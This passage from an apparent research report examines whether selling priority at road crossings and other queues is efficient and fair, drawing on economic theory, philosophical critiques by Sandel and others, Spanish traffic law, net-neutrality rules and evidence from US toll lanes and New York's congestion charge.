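If one side of the market is much poorer than the other, the best rules work like a tax. Buyers pay more than sellers receive, and the difference goes to the poorer side in equal payments. If inequality within one side is wide, and people's choices in the market reveal who is poor, it may be best to control the price and ration the good. At a crossing where drivers pay each other, those who yield are the sellers, so both kinds of inequality could matter.

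Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, gives a more exact condition for a simpler case, in which a seller allocates identical goods. Each person has a welfare weight, which is the social value of giving that person one dollar. Dworczak assumes that willingness to pay is spread evenly over its range and that all revenue goes back to people in equal payments. When people are grouped by willingness to pay, a single price is best if no group's average welfare weight is more than twice the population average. Otherwise, rationing can be best, depending on the cost of supply.

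Rationing in this model means offering a choice between a high price for a guaranteed place and a lower price for a chance at one. People who would pay the most tend to choose the guarantee, so the lower price goes to people who would pay less.

The threshold of twice the average is hard to meet. If half the population is like A and half is like B, a dollar does A five times as much good as it does B, but only 1.67 times as much as it does the average person. Under Dworczak's assumptions, a price would therefore be better than rationing even if bids revealed exactly who was poor. This is in large part because the equal payments give A a share of what B pays.

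Free allocation becomes more attractive when the seller cannot hand out cash. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) consider a group the seller can identify, such as people below a certain income. They find that the seller should offer some of the lowest-quality goods free and ration them if everyone in the group wants the good and a dollar given to its average member would do more good than a dollar of revenue. People willing to pay more can buy better quality at a reduced price. For example, a clinic might offer free appointments with a long wait and charge a modest fee for earlier ones.

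Akbarpour and colleagues still expect market prices to be best in many settings, and perhaps most. Prices work well for cheap everyday goods, because willingness to pay for them mostly reflects taste. They also work well for any good if the revenue goes to a valuable cause. A few cents for priority at one crossing seems to count as a cheap everyday purchase, but a commuter's bill of $500 a year does not. And if a private operator keeps the revenue, it does not go to a valuable cause.

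Other sellers can also limit what a designer can achieve. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) studies planners who cannot freely redistribute cash and whose customers can always turn to a private market. Competition from other sellers is a realistic concern for hotel bookings, but less so for a crossing everyone has to use.

### When customers lose as a group

Selling priority can leave customers worse off even if it puts them in the most efficient order. Suppose A and B would otherwise have an equal chance of going first for free. That chance is worth 6 cents to A and 10 to B, or 16 cents in total. In the auction, A gets nothing, and B pays 12 cents for a turn worth 20, a gain of 8. The turn goes to the person who would pay more for it, but the two drivers together are 8 cents worse off than with the free chance, while the operator gains 12.

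Lin and Jabari (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Economic Instruments in Intersection Operation*, compared a second-price auction with giving each car an equal chance of going first. They used survey data on drivers in San Diego, whose median value of time was $30 an hour, matched pairs of cars at random, and assumed honest bids. Only drivers with high values of time gained from the auction, while those at or below the median did better with equal chances.

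Gershkov and Winter (2023), in *Gainers and Losers in Priority Services*, find that a monopolist that sells priority often leaves customers worse off in total, and can leave every one of them worse off. Priority makes the service more efficient, but the monopolist raises its revenue by more than the efficiency gain. Competition does not necessarily solve this, because two rival firms may compete much less on the price of priority than expected. Customers can gain if selling priority attracts people who would not otherwise have bought the service.

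Everyone could lose even when nobody has to buy priority. Lariviere explains how this can happen when all customers value a service equally but differ in how much they mind waiting. Suppose the service is worth 100 cents to everyone, and customers would pay different amounts, up to 10 cents, to avoid a minute's wait. With a single line, everyone waits 4 minutes and pays 60 cents. The seller then splits the line in two. The more impatient half wait 2 minutes and pay 80 cents, and the others wait 6 minutes and pay 64 cents.

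A patient customer, for whom a minute of waiting costs 1 cent, used to gain 36 cents by buying and now gains 30. An impatient customer, for whom a minute costs 7 cents, used to gain 12 cents and now gains 6. Both still buy because they still gain something. With a single line, the seller had to keep the price low enough to attract the most impatient customers, and everyone else benefited. Once those customers have a faster line, the seller can charge everyone more.

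If customers who mind waiting more also value the service more, whether customers as a group gain from paid priority depends on how their waiting costs vary. They gain when there is a long tail of people with very high waiting costs. The least impatient buyer determines the price of priority, so people with much higher costs get it for far less than they would have paid. But the gain is measured in money, and a few very rich customers could produce such a tail on their own. The total could then rise while most people lost.

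Adding a paid fast lane to a free line has a different effect. *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues* (Corvalan, 2025) analyses this for a service with a fixed number of places. Suppose everyone used to wait 30 minutes, but now people wait 40 minutes in the free line and 10 in the paid lane. A rich person might be willing to wait up to 15 extra minutes to avoid the fee. Paying it gets them served 20 minutes sooner than before, so the change leaves them better off. A poor person would rather wait than pay, so they wait 10 minutes longer than before.

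For someone in the middle, the fee might hurt as much as a 25-minute wait. That person buys the fast lane because not buying it now means an extra 30 minutes in line. But the fee and the 10-minute wait together are as bad as a 35-minute wait, which is worse than the original 30. Corvalan concludes that using a paid lane does not show that someone prefers a system with one. So an agent's regular purchases of priority are weak evidence that its user benefits from the market.

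In Corvalan's model, income alone determines who gains and who loses, regardless of how much people value the service. This is partly because he assumes that an hour of waiting is equally bad for everyone. If some people were in more of a hurry than others, a poor person with an emergency might also benefit from the fast lane.

### Selling priority and redistributing income separately

Many economists would reply that A's real problem is a low income, and that a crossing is the wrong place to fix it. They would sell the turn to B and use taxes to help A. The turn is worth 12 cents to A and 20 cents to B, so if B went first and paid A any amount in between, both would be better off than if A went first. Income taxes can also help poor people who never use the crossing. This is a serious answer to the objection about welfare, though someone who thinks places in line should never be for sale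 would reject it.

Its formal basis is a theorem that Atkinson and Stiglitz published in 1976. If people differ only in their ability to earn, and their preferences between goods don't depend on how much they work, a government should redistribute through income tax alone. Interfering with the prices of particular goods would add waste without helping the poor any further. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, extend this result to people with different needs and tastes, on three conditions:

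- Among people with the same earning ability, an extra dollar is worth the same whatever their needs and tastes.
- Society's concern for a person depends on earning ability and not on needs or tastes.
- Needs and tastes are unrelated to earning ability.

If any of these fails, intervening in the market can help even under the best possible income tax. All three could easily fail for priority. A low-paid worker who has to visit a sick parent every evening might spend more on priority than a colleague with the same wage, and have less left for food. An extra dollar would then matter more to that worker, but an income tax treats the two colleagues alike. In a case like this, Doligalski and colleagues find that the best policy subsidises small purchases of the good and taxes large ones.

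Whether the model supports a tax or a subsidy depends on how need is linked to earning ability. It supports a subsidy if low-paid shift workers are keener on priority than other people because they lose wages when they are late, and a tax if high earners are keener. The model has only two levels of earning ability, and people at the lower level earn nothing, so it is a better guide to whether to tax or subsidize than to how much.

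Even where the theorem holds, somebody has to make the transfer. Weitzman observed that the necessary compensation is "practically never paid". Dworczak adds that the usual argument for redistributing first and then leaving markets alone fails when governments cannot observe who needs help. City governments often have little control over taxes, as Akbarpour and colleagues note, and a company that runs a booking platform has none.

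Existing taxes do not solve the problem either, because people bid from their after-tax income. If A and B have $20 and $100 an hour after taxes and benefits, B still goes first. Unless A gets some of the money from the sale, A suffers 6 units of harm without compensation.

### What could an agent report besides a bid?

A bid combines the harm of waiting and the marginal utility of money in a single number. An agent with access to its user's calendar, messages and bank account may have information about each. If A's agent reported 6 units of harm and B's reported 2, the intersection manager could send A first without charging either user.

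But if agents lose nothing by exaggerating, both will report the highest number the system allows, and the manager will learn nothing. Claims of poverty have the same weakness. Akbarpour and colleagues point out that if a seller offered better terms to people who expected to earn little in future, everyone would claim to expect low earnings.

Catching exaggeration is difficult because urgency is private and changes from day to day. Elokda and colleagues say that a system could in principle compare how often each user claims to be in a hurry, over a long period, with how often that user should be. This would require knowing the expected rate and having the same people meet repeatedly, and they consider it infeasible to keep such histories for a large population. Under their alternative, karma, users give up points each time they claim urgency.

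Even honest agents would need a common scale for harm. Two agents built on different models might rate the same missed appointment at 3 and 6 units of harm, and the user whose agent gave the higher rating would go first.

Agents could send evidence along with their claims. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the best rule when claims can be checked but checking takes effort. One participant is favoured by default, and another can displace them only by claiming a need above a certain threshold. Small claims then don't need checking. This could work for a hospital appointment or a hotel room, but probably not for a turn at a crossing, where a check might take more effort than the turn is worth.

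Evidence can also support the facts without showing how much they matter. An airline could confirm that a traveller has a three o'clock flight, but not whether missing it would mean losing a job or spending a pleasant extra night in a hotel.

Income is easier to document than harm. If the manager knew that A earned $20 an hour and B earned $100, it could calculate from their bids of 12 and 20 cents that A faced 6 units of harm and B faced 2, provided that the assumption about logarithmic utility was right and the agents kept bidding honestly. But current income is an imperfect measure of how much a given sum matters to someone. A medical student may earn less than a cleaner this year but expect to earn several times as much in ten years.

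## Is it unfair to sell places in line?

Selling places in line is hardest to defend when a public body runs the line and people cannot avoid it, as at a road crossing, and easiest for things people can do without, such as a theme-park ride. Part of the objection is that wealth distorts bids, but some critics would object even if every bid matched its user's need exactly. They think people should stand as equals in certain lines, and that charging for places prevents this.

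### Equal standing

When everyone waits their turn, being rich gives no advantage. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2013), the political philosopher Michael Sandel calls this the ethic of the queue and argues that some activities depend on it.

His main example is the US Congress, whose committees give the public seats at hearings in order of arrival. Lobbyists pay companies $36 to $60 an hour to have someone hold a place for them, so a seat can cost $1,000 or more. The people who wait, some of them homeless, earn $10 to $20 an hour. At one hearing on climate change, paid stand-ins had taken every available seat before a group of environmentalists arrived.

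Sandel objects that paid line-standing at Congress is unfair to citizens who cannot pay, and that it degrades Congress by treating access to public debate as a product, which he calls corruption. To separate the two objections, he imagines taxing lobbyists to fund vouchers that ordinary citizens could use to hire line-standers. The vouchers might make access fairer, but access would still be for sale. In *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning* (2013), he suggests that a lottery with non-transferable tickets might suit equal citizenship better than either queueing or paying.

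Walzer reaches a similar position through different reasoning in *Spheres of Justice*. He objects less to inequality itself than to domination, which occurs when people use an advantage in one part of life to get ahead in all the others. Societies guard against this by blocking some exchanges. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of Walzer's chapter on money, lists votes, official decisions, criminal justice and exemption from jury duty among the things money may not buy. Walzer reasons from shared understandings, so whether right of way belongs on that list depends on how a community thinks of its roads. Drivers who accept both toll motorways and free city streets seem to think of them in more than one way.

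Brennan and Jaworski give the most direct reply in *Markets without Limits*. They argue that anything people may do for free, they may also do for money. A parent may hold a place in line for a child at a theme park, so a stranger may charge for the same service. They accept exceptions only where something other than the sale makes the act wrong. For example, paid line-standing is wrong if the park forbids it, because visitors have agreed not to do it.

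By this reasoning, if the shopper may let the traveller go first at a crossing, she may also accept 20 cents for it. The argument is weaker for an auction run by a city. A city may not give right of way to the mayor's friends for free, so we can't conclude from this principle that it may sell right of way to the highest bidder. Even between two drivers, the one who yields also delays the cars behind, whose passengers haven't agreed to the delay.

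Other critics accept that markets can be unfair but doubt that the idea of corruption helps. The philosopher Debra Satz, in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, agrees with Sandel that markets shape culture and relationships, but finds that worries about corruption offer little guidance on where to allow markets. Peacock (2023), in *Commodifying the Queue*, finds Sandel's account of corruption in congressional queues unsatisfactory. In Peacock's alternative account, the corruption would disappear if society corrected its background inequalities. If Peacock is right, complaints about unfairness and corruption are harder to separate than the voucher example suggests.

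Researchers can test one part of the corruption argument, the prediction that prices weaken other reasons for treating people well. Sandel cites a study of Israeli childcare centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections increased, apparently because parents stopped feeling guilty and treated the fine as a fee. Sandel also observes that most people will let someone with an urgent need go ahead of them for free. If agents charged for every turn, the late traveller might have to pay for a place that people used to give up for free. The childcare study is only suggestive here, though, because passengers may not notice that they have sold anything when their software trades turns in milliseconds.

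### Justice in traffic control

Congress is a special case because its hearings are part of democratic government. Mladenović, McPherson and Abbas argue in *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?* that equality also matters at ordinary crossings. They define equal access as the extent to which all users of a traffic system have the same rights and privileges of movement.

Mladenović and colleagues give several reasons for wanting equal access to roads. Freedom of movement is arguably a human right, and people need it to exercise other rights, such as education and political participation. Roads and traffic signals are also public institutions, which a just society arguably has to make equally available. Their last reason is about what unequal access would express. They think an auction threatens to bring back a "plutocratic variant" of the old rule that people had to make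 way for anyone of higher rank, with wealth in place of rank.

Somebody has to go first at each crossing, so equal access does not require everyone to have the same wait there. Mladenović and colleagues see no injustice in unequal waits if the rules don't put particular people at a disadvantage across the whole network. A lottery meets this condition because its losers change from one crossing to the next, but an auction among people of very unequal wealth does not, because the same people can keep losing.

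Mladenović and colleagues also see the appeal of an auction, beyond the usual point that delays hurt some people more than others. Reasonable people disagree about which trips matter most, and an influential liberal view holds that governments should avoid settling such disagreements for their citizens. An auction lets people judge the importance of their own trips. Still, Mladenović and colleagues say that if they had to choose, they would keep equal access and give up ranking trips by importance. They hope to avoid the choice by using credits that money cannot buy.

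Defenders of pricing can reply that equal access serves people badly in an emergency. Under a lottery or arrival order, someone rushing to a hospital in an ordinary car can do nothing to get there sooner. Pricing lets even a poor driver pay for priority on a day when it matters. Bidding 50 cents at each of 20 crossings would cost at most $10, which many people on low incomes could afford once a year.

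The value of that option depends on what the driver gives up on other days. Suppose a commuter passes 40 crossings a day for 250 days a year, always meets one other car, and waits five seconds whenever the other car goes first. In a lottery, the commuter loses half the time. In an auction, a commuter who never bids might lose every time, which adds 5,000 waits a year, or about seven hours. On the emergency trip, winning all 20 crossings instead of half of them saves 50 seconds. With one such trip a year, the commuter benefits overall only if a second saved in the emergency is worth about 500 ordinary ones. That is possible if a life is at stake, but unlikely for a late train. With ten urgent trips a year, the figure falls to about 50. Paying drivers who yield would also make the auction better for the commuter.

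People also start with unequal access to transport. Mladenović and colleagues acknowledge that people with disabilities often lack opportunities for movement that others have, and they set aside the question of who has access to a car. An auction would add inequality among drivers to a system that already does little for many people who don't drive.

### Adding to existing disadvantage

Paid priority can also make an existing disadvantage worse. A cleaner who cannot afford to bid arrives late and loses an hour's pay, which leaves less money for bidding the next day. A salaried manager might lose nothing by arriving ten minutes late, but can easily afford to bid. Opponents of paid express lanes on American motorways call them "Lexus lanes" and say they add to the advantages of wealth and send the poor to the back of the line.

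Sandel describes a case in which the effect on other people is easy to count. Some American doctors offer "concierge" care, which gives patients prompt appointments for an annual fee. A family doctor may have 3,000 patients, but doctors in one concierge chain take no more than 600. If a doctor with 3,000 patients joins the chain, at least 2,400 people have to find another doctor, and the practices that take them become more crowded.

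At a busy crossing, one car can usually move up only if another moves back. This weakens the comparison made by people who defend express lanes, who point out that FedEx charges more for overnight delivery and nobody calls that unfair. FedEx can use the extra money to run more planes, so one customer's urgent parcel need not delay another's.

A better reply, which Brennan makes in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Sandel on Queuing*, is that queues take time, and people have unequal amounts of free time, just as they have unequal amounts of money. Queues favour the retired, the unemployed and people with few responsibilities. At 20, Brennan had plenty of time to stand in line for free Shakespeare tickets, but at 33 he had a job and could not. The same is true of a low-paid parent with two jobs, who may be short of both time and money. Sandel accepts that queues favour people with free time, but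 sees no reason to assume that willingness to pay measures how much someone wants a thing better than willingness to wait does.

The reply is strong for theatre tickets, where people get a better place by giving up a morning, but weak at a crossing, where having time to spare doesn't get anyone ahead.

Agents further weaken the link between waiting and getting a place, because they wait on their users' behalf. Sandel describes how about 900 campsites in Yosemite National Park, at $20 a night, sold out within minutes of becoming available each month, and scalpers then offered them for $100 to $150. Having an agent refresh a booking page takes almost none of the user's time, so people no longer have to give up their time to wait in an online queue full of agents.

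Brennan also thinks that critics of markets look at too short a period. Over the long run, markets make most goods cheaper, and rich buyers help pay for the improvements. The price of light in Britain, measured in hours of labour, fell by about 97% between 1850 and 1890. Unlike light, however, first places in line can't be produced in greater numbers. If everyone at a crossing buys priority, somebody still goes last. The revenue could shorten the line for everyone, but only if the seller spends it on improvements such as better roads or more doctors.

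Libertarians also defend selling more generally on grounds of freedom, saying that others should not stop two adults from trading if they violate nobody's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) traces the usual form of this argument to a right to do as one likes with one's own property. A turn at a public crossing is not obviously anyone's property, so somebody must decide who owns it before the argument can apply. The entry also notes that strict property rights can leave some people so poor that it is questionable in what sense they are free.

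### What people consider fair

Most people in the best-known surveys think a queue is fairer than a price. In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver about the fairest way for a football team to allocate scarce tickets to a popular game. A queue seemed fairest to 68%, a lottery to 28% and an auction to 4%. Three-quarters ranked the auction least fair.

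Frey and Pommerehne (1993), in *On the Fairness of Pricing*, asked people in Zurich and Berlin about a seller on a hilltop who had 100 bottles of water for 200 thirsty hikers. Of those asked, 76% thought it fair to serve people in order of arrival, 43% to let the authorities distribute the water, 27% to raise the price and 14% to draw lots. The lottery did worse than the price increase, whereas in a Canadian survey it did much better. The difference may be due to the goods involved, since a random draw seems a strange way to share water among thirsty people. Neither survey offered distribution by need as a separate option, and both are decades old, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge bids made by software.

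People in real lines object less to priority than these answers suggest. In a field experiment reported in *A Market for Time* (2003), a stranger offered people waiting in line up to $10 to cut in. Most agreed, and higher offers persuaded more people, but only a small minority took the money. The paper attributes this reluctance to take the money partly to a feeling that people should not exploit a shortage. The offer seems to have worked mainly by showing how much the stranger needed to go first.

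An agent that sells its user's turn would not share this reluctance unless someone had designed it to. It might accept 20 cents from a stranger in a hurry when its user would have been embarrassed to take the money. An agent's bid is also a weaker sign of need than a person's offer of a $10 note, because the agent may routinely bid at every crossing.

### Lines people cannot avoid

Much of the disagreement comes from applying one rule to very different goods. Sandel says that whether it is wrong for a call centre to answer its best customers first depends on whether they are calling about an overdraft fee or an appendectomy. In an interview for PBS's *What Money Can't Buy and What It Shouldn't Buy*, he makes a similar distinction at airports between paying for better parking or early boarding and paying to skip ahead at the security check. Critics of paid security lanes say that all passengers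 should share the burden of keeping terrorists off planes. The airlines reply that everyone gets the same screening and only the wait differs.

Paying to skip a line is especially weak evidence that people accept the arrangement when they cannot reasonably avoid the line. A family that dislikes a theme park's $149 front-of-line pass can spend the day elsewhere, but most commuters cannot stay off the roads, and a sick person cannot sensibly give up seeing a doctor.

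Fairness also depends on what remains for people who don't pay. Sandel describes Beijing hospitals where an appointment ticket cost 14 yuan, or about $2, but scalpers hired people to collect the tickets and resold them for hundreds of dollars. Patients who could not pay might queue for days. Concierge medicine in the United States also lets wealthy patients get ahead of others, but Sandel treats it differently because Americans who cannot afford it can generally find decent care elsewhere.

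By these standards, two agents bargaining over a holiday room raise little concern, because the loser can stay somewhere else. Selling places in a line for computing time could raise little concern or a lot, depending on whether the delayed job is a holiday video or the analysis of a medical scan. Crossings are harder to judge because each wait is trivial, but drivers cannot avoid them and may face dozens a day. In some lines, people may need to be treated as equals even when nobody's welfare is at risk. The Prindle Institute, discussing the public queue to pay respects to Queen Elizabeth II, concludes that waiting together expressed equality better than paid time slots would have, even though it favoured people with time to spare.

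### Auctioned crossings under Spanish law

Lawyers have to turn these objections into rules. Santos and colleagues, a team of legal scholars and computer scientists, broke Vasirani and Ossowski's auction design into eight features and looked for conflicts with Spanish law and the international rules behind it, including the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals.

| Feature of the auction | Legal position | Proposed change |
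|---|---|---|
| Cars cross only in slots that the intersection manager assigns | Traffic law does not provide for fully self-driving cars | Change the law |
| The manager gives each space to one car at a time | Traffic law does not provide for intersection managers | Change the law |
| Cars must request a slot | No conflict | None |
| A sealed-bid auction decides who gets it | No conflict | None |
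| The operator makes a profit | No conflict if a private company holds a public concession | None |
| Every bid must beat a reserve price | Drivers must have a way to use public roads for free | Free crossing after a certain wait |
| The reserve price has no upper limit | Public authorities set maximum prices | A maximum price |
| Each crossing sets its own price | Authorities must cooperate and use infrastructure efficiently | A maximum price |

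The main conflict in this analysis comes from the auction's reserve price, because a driver who will not pay it can never cross. Selling turns by auction is not itself a problem. Spanish roads are public property, and by law their ordinary use is free and equally open to all, while special or exclusive uses require permission. Driving is an ordinary use and an expression of freedom of movement. Santos and colleagues would therefore let any driver cross for free after a certain wait, and would tell drivers how long the wait will be so they can decide whether to pay. They would also accept a free alternative route.

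This answers part of Mladenović and colleagues' objection, since nobody would be shut out. But Santos and colleagues do not say how long the wait should be. A free turn after one minute would protect poor drivers much better than one after twenty, and a long enough wait would make the right almost worthless.

Vasirani and Ossowski's formula has no price limit, so it keeps raising the price for as long as too many cars arrive. Santos and colleagues propose a maximum. Once the price reached it, the crossing would temporarily stop taking reservations, so even drivers willing to pay more would have to wait or go another way. They also suggest limiting how many reservations each driver can make in a month or a year, which would stop the wealthiest from buying priority every time.

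Equality before the law is a looser requirement than equal access in Mladenović and colleagues' sense. Spanish law lets authorities treat road users differently on objective and reasonable grounds, such as a lorry's weight or a car's pollution. The Spanish Supreme Court held in 2002 that charging some users a higher toll than others did not breach the constitution's guarantee of equality. Santos and colleagues use this freedom to favour people with less money or greater need. Ambulances, fire engines and police cars on duty would cross first and pay nothing. Drivers on low incomes, disabled drivers, full cars and low-emission vehicles could get discounts or have their bids multiplied.

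Some of this advice is hard to combine. Santos and colleagues also warn against basing prices on profiles of individual users, but an operator cannot give a low-income discount without knowing what people earn. The team wants operators to keep records of bids and reservations, usually for five years, so that auditors can check for discrimination. These records would also show where people went and how much they were willing to pay to get there, which is one reason the team stresses data protection.

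Their conclusions about freedom of movement are inconsistent as well. They write in one passage that the auction would violate it because no car can cross for free, and in another that auctioned crossings violate neither freedom of movement nor equality. These statements are compatible only if, in the second, they assume that designers have added a free crossing. EU law would not require one, since it lets member states pay for roads through taxes or nondiscriminatory tolls.

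The statutes and judgments in the study date from 2019 or earlier, so details may have changed, especially for self-driving cars. Santos and colleagues raise a problem specific to delegates. They think contract law's traditional tests for true consent do not suit a deal between a car's agent and an intersection manager. They call for reform of the law but do not say who should bear the loss when an agent bids more than its user would have wanted.

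### Paid priority on the internet

Legislators have dealt with a similar question about data. When a network is congested, data waits in line, and an internet provider could charge websites to have theirs sent first, a practice called paid prioritisation. Opponents fear that large companies would pay for priority and leave new or non-commercial sites with slower service.

Since April 2016, the EU's open internet regulation, Regulation 2015/2120, has required internet access providers to treat all traffic equally, whoever sends or receives it. Providers may manage traffic for technical reasons but not for commercial ones, so they cannot sell priority to websites. Customers can still pay for a faster connection.

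American rules on paid prioritisation have changed several times. The Federal Communications Commission banned it in 2015, repealed the ban in 2017 and voted to restore it in 2024. In January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules, leaving the country without a federal ban, though California has had its own state ban since 2018. The judges held that federal law classes broadband as an "information service", over which the Commission lacks the power to impose such rules. They did not decide whether selling precedence is fair.

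The EU regulation also lets providers offer specialised services that need better quality than ordinary internet access can give, but only if the network has enough capacity for them and ordinary access does not get worse. This exception is stricter than the Spanish proposal. An auctioned crossing with a free turn after a wait would probably not qualify at rush hour, because giving priority to people who pay would lengthen the wait for everyone else.

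## What has happened where priority is already for sale?

On American toll lanes, drivers of every income pay for faster trips. Richer households pay more often, but most paying drivers use the lanes only occasionally. On Arbitrum, a blockchain network where software bids for priority every minute, three companies have won almost every auction.

### Express toll lanes

On some motorways, drivers can pay to use an express toll lane or stay in the free lanes beside it. The toll rises with traffic, which keeps the paid lane moving. On Interstate 405 near Seattle, software sets a new toll every five minutes. In 2019 the toll ranged from 75 cents to $10, and buses and carpools travelled free.

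*Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?* (Cook and Li, 2024) reports that drivers who started the full 17-mile southbound trip just after 8 a.m. took 37 to 52 minutes in the free lanes on the middle half of days, and 19 to 33 minutes in the toll lanes. The toll had reached its $10 maximum on most of those mornings. Tolls elsewhere can be much higher. In October 2026, a driver said that a round trip on Virginia's I-66 had cost her over $100 (Potomac Local News, *Woman says I-66 express lanes cost her more than $100 round trip*, 2026).

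Higher-income households made more trips in the I-405 toll lanes in 2018, but most users did not have high incomes, although opponents call such lanes "Lexus lanes" for the rich. In *I-405 Express Toll Lanes*, Leung, McCartan and colleagues (2024) analysed records of every trip in the lanes during tolled hours that year, using neighbourhood data to estimate incomes. Of about 829,000 users, 48% took the lanes just once that year, and only 8% of accounts used them more than 40 times.

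*Who uses the HOT lanes?*, a summary of the same research, compares a household on $200,000 a year with one on $50,000. It measures benefit as the money value of a faster and more predictable trip, minus the toll. The richer household used the lanes 133% more but benefited 21% less per trip, so its total benefit was 86% higher. Nearly all drivers could expect a benefit of between $1.50 and $2 a trip.

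The two teams explain the poorer drivers' larger gains differently. Leung and colleagues point to the time of day, since low-income drivers travelled more at peak hours, when the toll lanes saved the most time. They say geography does not explain the difference. Cook and Li think geography is the main reason. Poorer drivers tended to live further out, and the toll rose more slowly with distance than the time saved did. Between 7 and 8 a.m., the median price of saving a minute was $14.65 on one of the shortest routes and 48 cents on the full route. Both explanations may be right, because Cook and Li modelled only the morning peak, so they could not compare peak with off-peak users.

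If geography matters as much as Cook and Li think, poorer drivers did well partly because the pricing formula happened to favour long trips. An auction at every crossing would not discount long trips, and someone who lived far out and passed 40 crossings would have to bid 40 times.

### Do richer drivers pay more for the same minute?

Cook and Li found that drivers from richer and poorer neighbourhoods who made the same trip chose the toll lanes at similar rates. They also reacted similarly when the software rounded the toll up instead of down. The average driver would pay an estimated $20.40 to save an hour, and the estimates for the middle 90% of drivers ranged only from $17.16 to $22.59. If the value drivers place on their time rose in proportion to income, as Levin and Boyles assumed in their Sioux Falls simulation, the range should be far wider.

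This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that bids reflect need, but one reason for caution is that Cook and Li did not know drivers' incomes. They used the median income of each driver's neighbourhood and the price of the car instead, which hide some of the differences between individuals.

A posted toll also doesn't show how much more people would have paid. If the toll is $10, a driver who would pay $11 and one who would pay $60 both pay $10 and get the same lane. In an auction, the driver willing to pay $60 would go first. So even if rich and poor drivers use a toll lane at similar rates, they might not win a similar share of auctions.

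### Did drivers gain overall?

Cook and Li compared the tolls with a hypothetical I-405 that had the same number of lanes, all free. On a typical morning, the tolls raised $37,600 but left southbound drivers $29,100 worse off as a group before any revenue was returned. The theory of paid priority suggests that drivers often lose in this way. If all the revenue went back to people, the net gain would have been $8,500. Every income group would have gained, and the poorest quarter would have gained the most, at $5,000 a day.

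Most of the net gain, $6,900 of the $8,500, came from having the toll lane as a backup. Drivers could leave home later because they could pay to avoid an unexpected jam. The poorer half of drivers received almost twice as much of this benefit as the richer half. This supports the argument that pricing helps people on the rare day when speed matters, but these drivers could also reach their destination in the free lanes, an option that an auction with a reserve price and no free turn would not provide.

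It also matters that the road used for comparison is hypothetical. The actual toll lanes replaced carpool lanes, and the state built an extra lane along half the route when it introduced tolls. Cook and Li say these other changes make the effect of pricing hard to isolate, which is partly why they used a model.

Many people in toll lanes have not paid for priority. In Minnesota, about 80% of those who use the lanes at busy times are carpoolers or bus passengers who travel free, according to the University of Minnesota's *Researchers study managed-lane equity—and identify metrics to measure and maximize it*. People with toll accounts have higher incomes, so averages for everyone in the lane can make the paying customers look less wealthy than they are.

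### Paying to avoid being late

On the Los Angeles ExpressLanes, the average morning toll was $3.73 and the average time saved was 4.3 minutes. Drivers therefore paid about $52 per hour saved, in a city where the average wage was about $20 an hour. Bento, Roth and Waxman (2020), in *The Value of Urgency*, argue that drivers were mostly paying to avoid being late, and that how many minutes they saved hardly mattered.

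The lanes are divided into segments, and drivers choose how many to buy. Bento and colleagues followed the same drivers across many mornings and split what they paid into three parts. One part grew with the time saved, another with the gain in reliability, and the third stayed the same however much time the driver saved. This fixed part, which they call the value of urgency, came to $3.24 a trip, or 87% of the average toll. Drivers valued ordinary time savings at only $8.19 an hour.

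A fixed payment could also arise because drivers overestimate how much time the lane saves or prefer driving in it. Overestimates do not seem to explain it, because the estimated value of urgency rose when the operator put up signs showing the predicted saving. Bento and colleagues also used the same drivers' weekend trips to separate urgency from other attractions of the lane.

This is some of the best evidence that people buy priority when they need it, but it is much weaker evidence on whether everyone who needs priority can afford it. Bento and colleagues had no information on incomes, and their data cover only drivers who paid. A cleaner who was late for work but could not spare $3.73 would have been in the free lanes and so would not appear in the data.

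The finding also creates a problem for agents that bid using a fixed value of time. An agent that valued its user's time at $8.19 an hour would offer 59 cents to save 4.3 minutes, and would stay in the free lanes even if the user was about to miss a job interview. At $52 an hour, it would keep paying on mornings when the user was in no hurry. To bid sensibly, it would need information about when the user had to arrive and what would happen if they were late.

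### New York's congestion charge

New York charges for road space but doesn't sell anyone a place ahead of others. Since January 5, 2025, most car drivers have paid a once-daily charge to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, $9 in the daytime and a quarter of that overnight. Once inside, everyone shares the same streets. The charge speeds up traffic by discouraging some people from driving.

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data from other large American cities to estimate how fast traffic in New York would have moved without its congestion charge. They found that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% after that, probably because some drivers returned when they learned that the roads were faster. Trips into the zone became 3.7% faster, trips out of it 6.2%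 faster, and even trips entirely outside it 0.4% to 1.9% faster.

Other measures give a different impression. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records, while the state's before-and-after figures show a 4% rise in 2025. Traffic can slow down over time and still be faster than it would have been without a charge. Only the Google Maps study tries to make that comparison, so it is the better guide to the charge's effect. Weekday entries have not rebounded either, and from March to mid-September 2026 they were 3.4% lower than in the same period of 2025.

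Drivers who pay save little time. Before the charge, the average trip into the zone took 36 minutes, according to an earlier draft of the study, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues' *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025). At the later paper's speeds, a driver saves about 1.3 minutes on the way in and, if the trip home is equally long, 2.1 minutes on the way back. The $9 charge equals 27 minutes' pay for someone who earns $20 an hour and about 5 minutes' pay for someone who earns $100.

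In New York, most of the benefit to drivers goes to people who pay nothing, because unpriced trips far outnumber priced ones. An auction at a crossing only changes the order of the cars, unless the cost discourages some people from driving. New York's results therefore support charging people to use crowded roads much more than they support selling the right to go first.

### Who pays and who stays away

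Most low-income New Yorkers were unlikely to pay the charge themselves. Streetsblog NYC's *De Blasio's Wrong* (2017) cites a Community Service Society report that found only 4% of workers in the outer boroughs commuted to Manhattan by car. The vast majority of those came from middle- or high-income households. These figures predate the charge by more than seven years and don't measure how it affected the poorer people who did drive.

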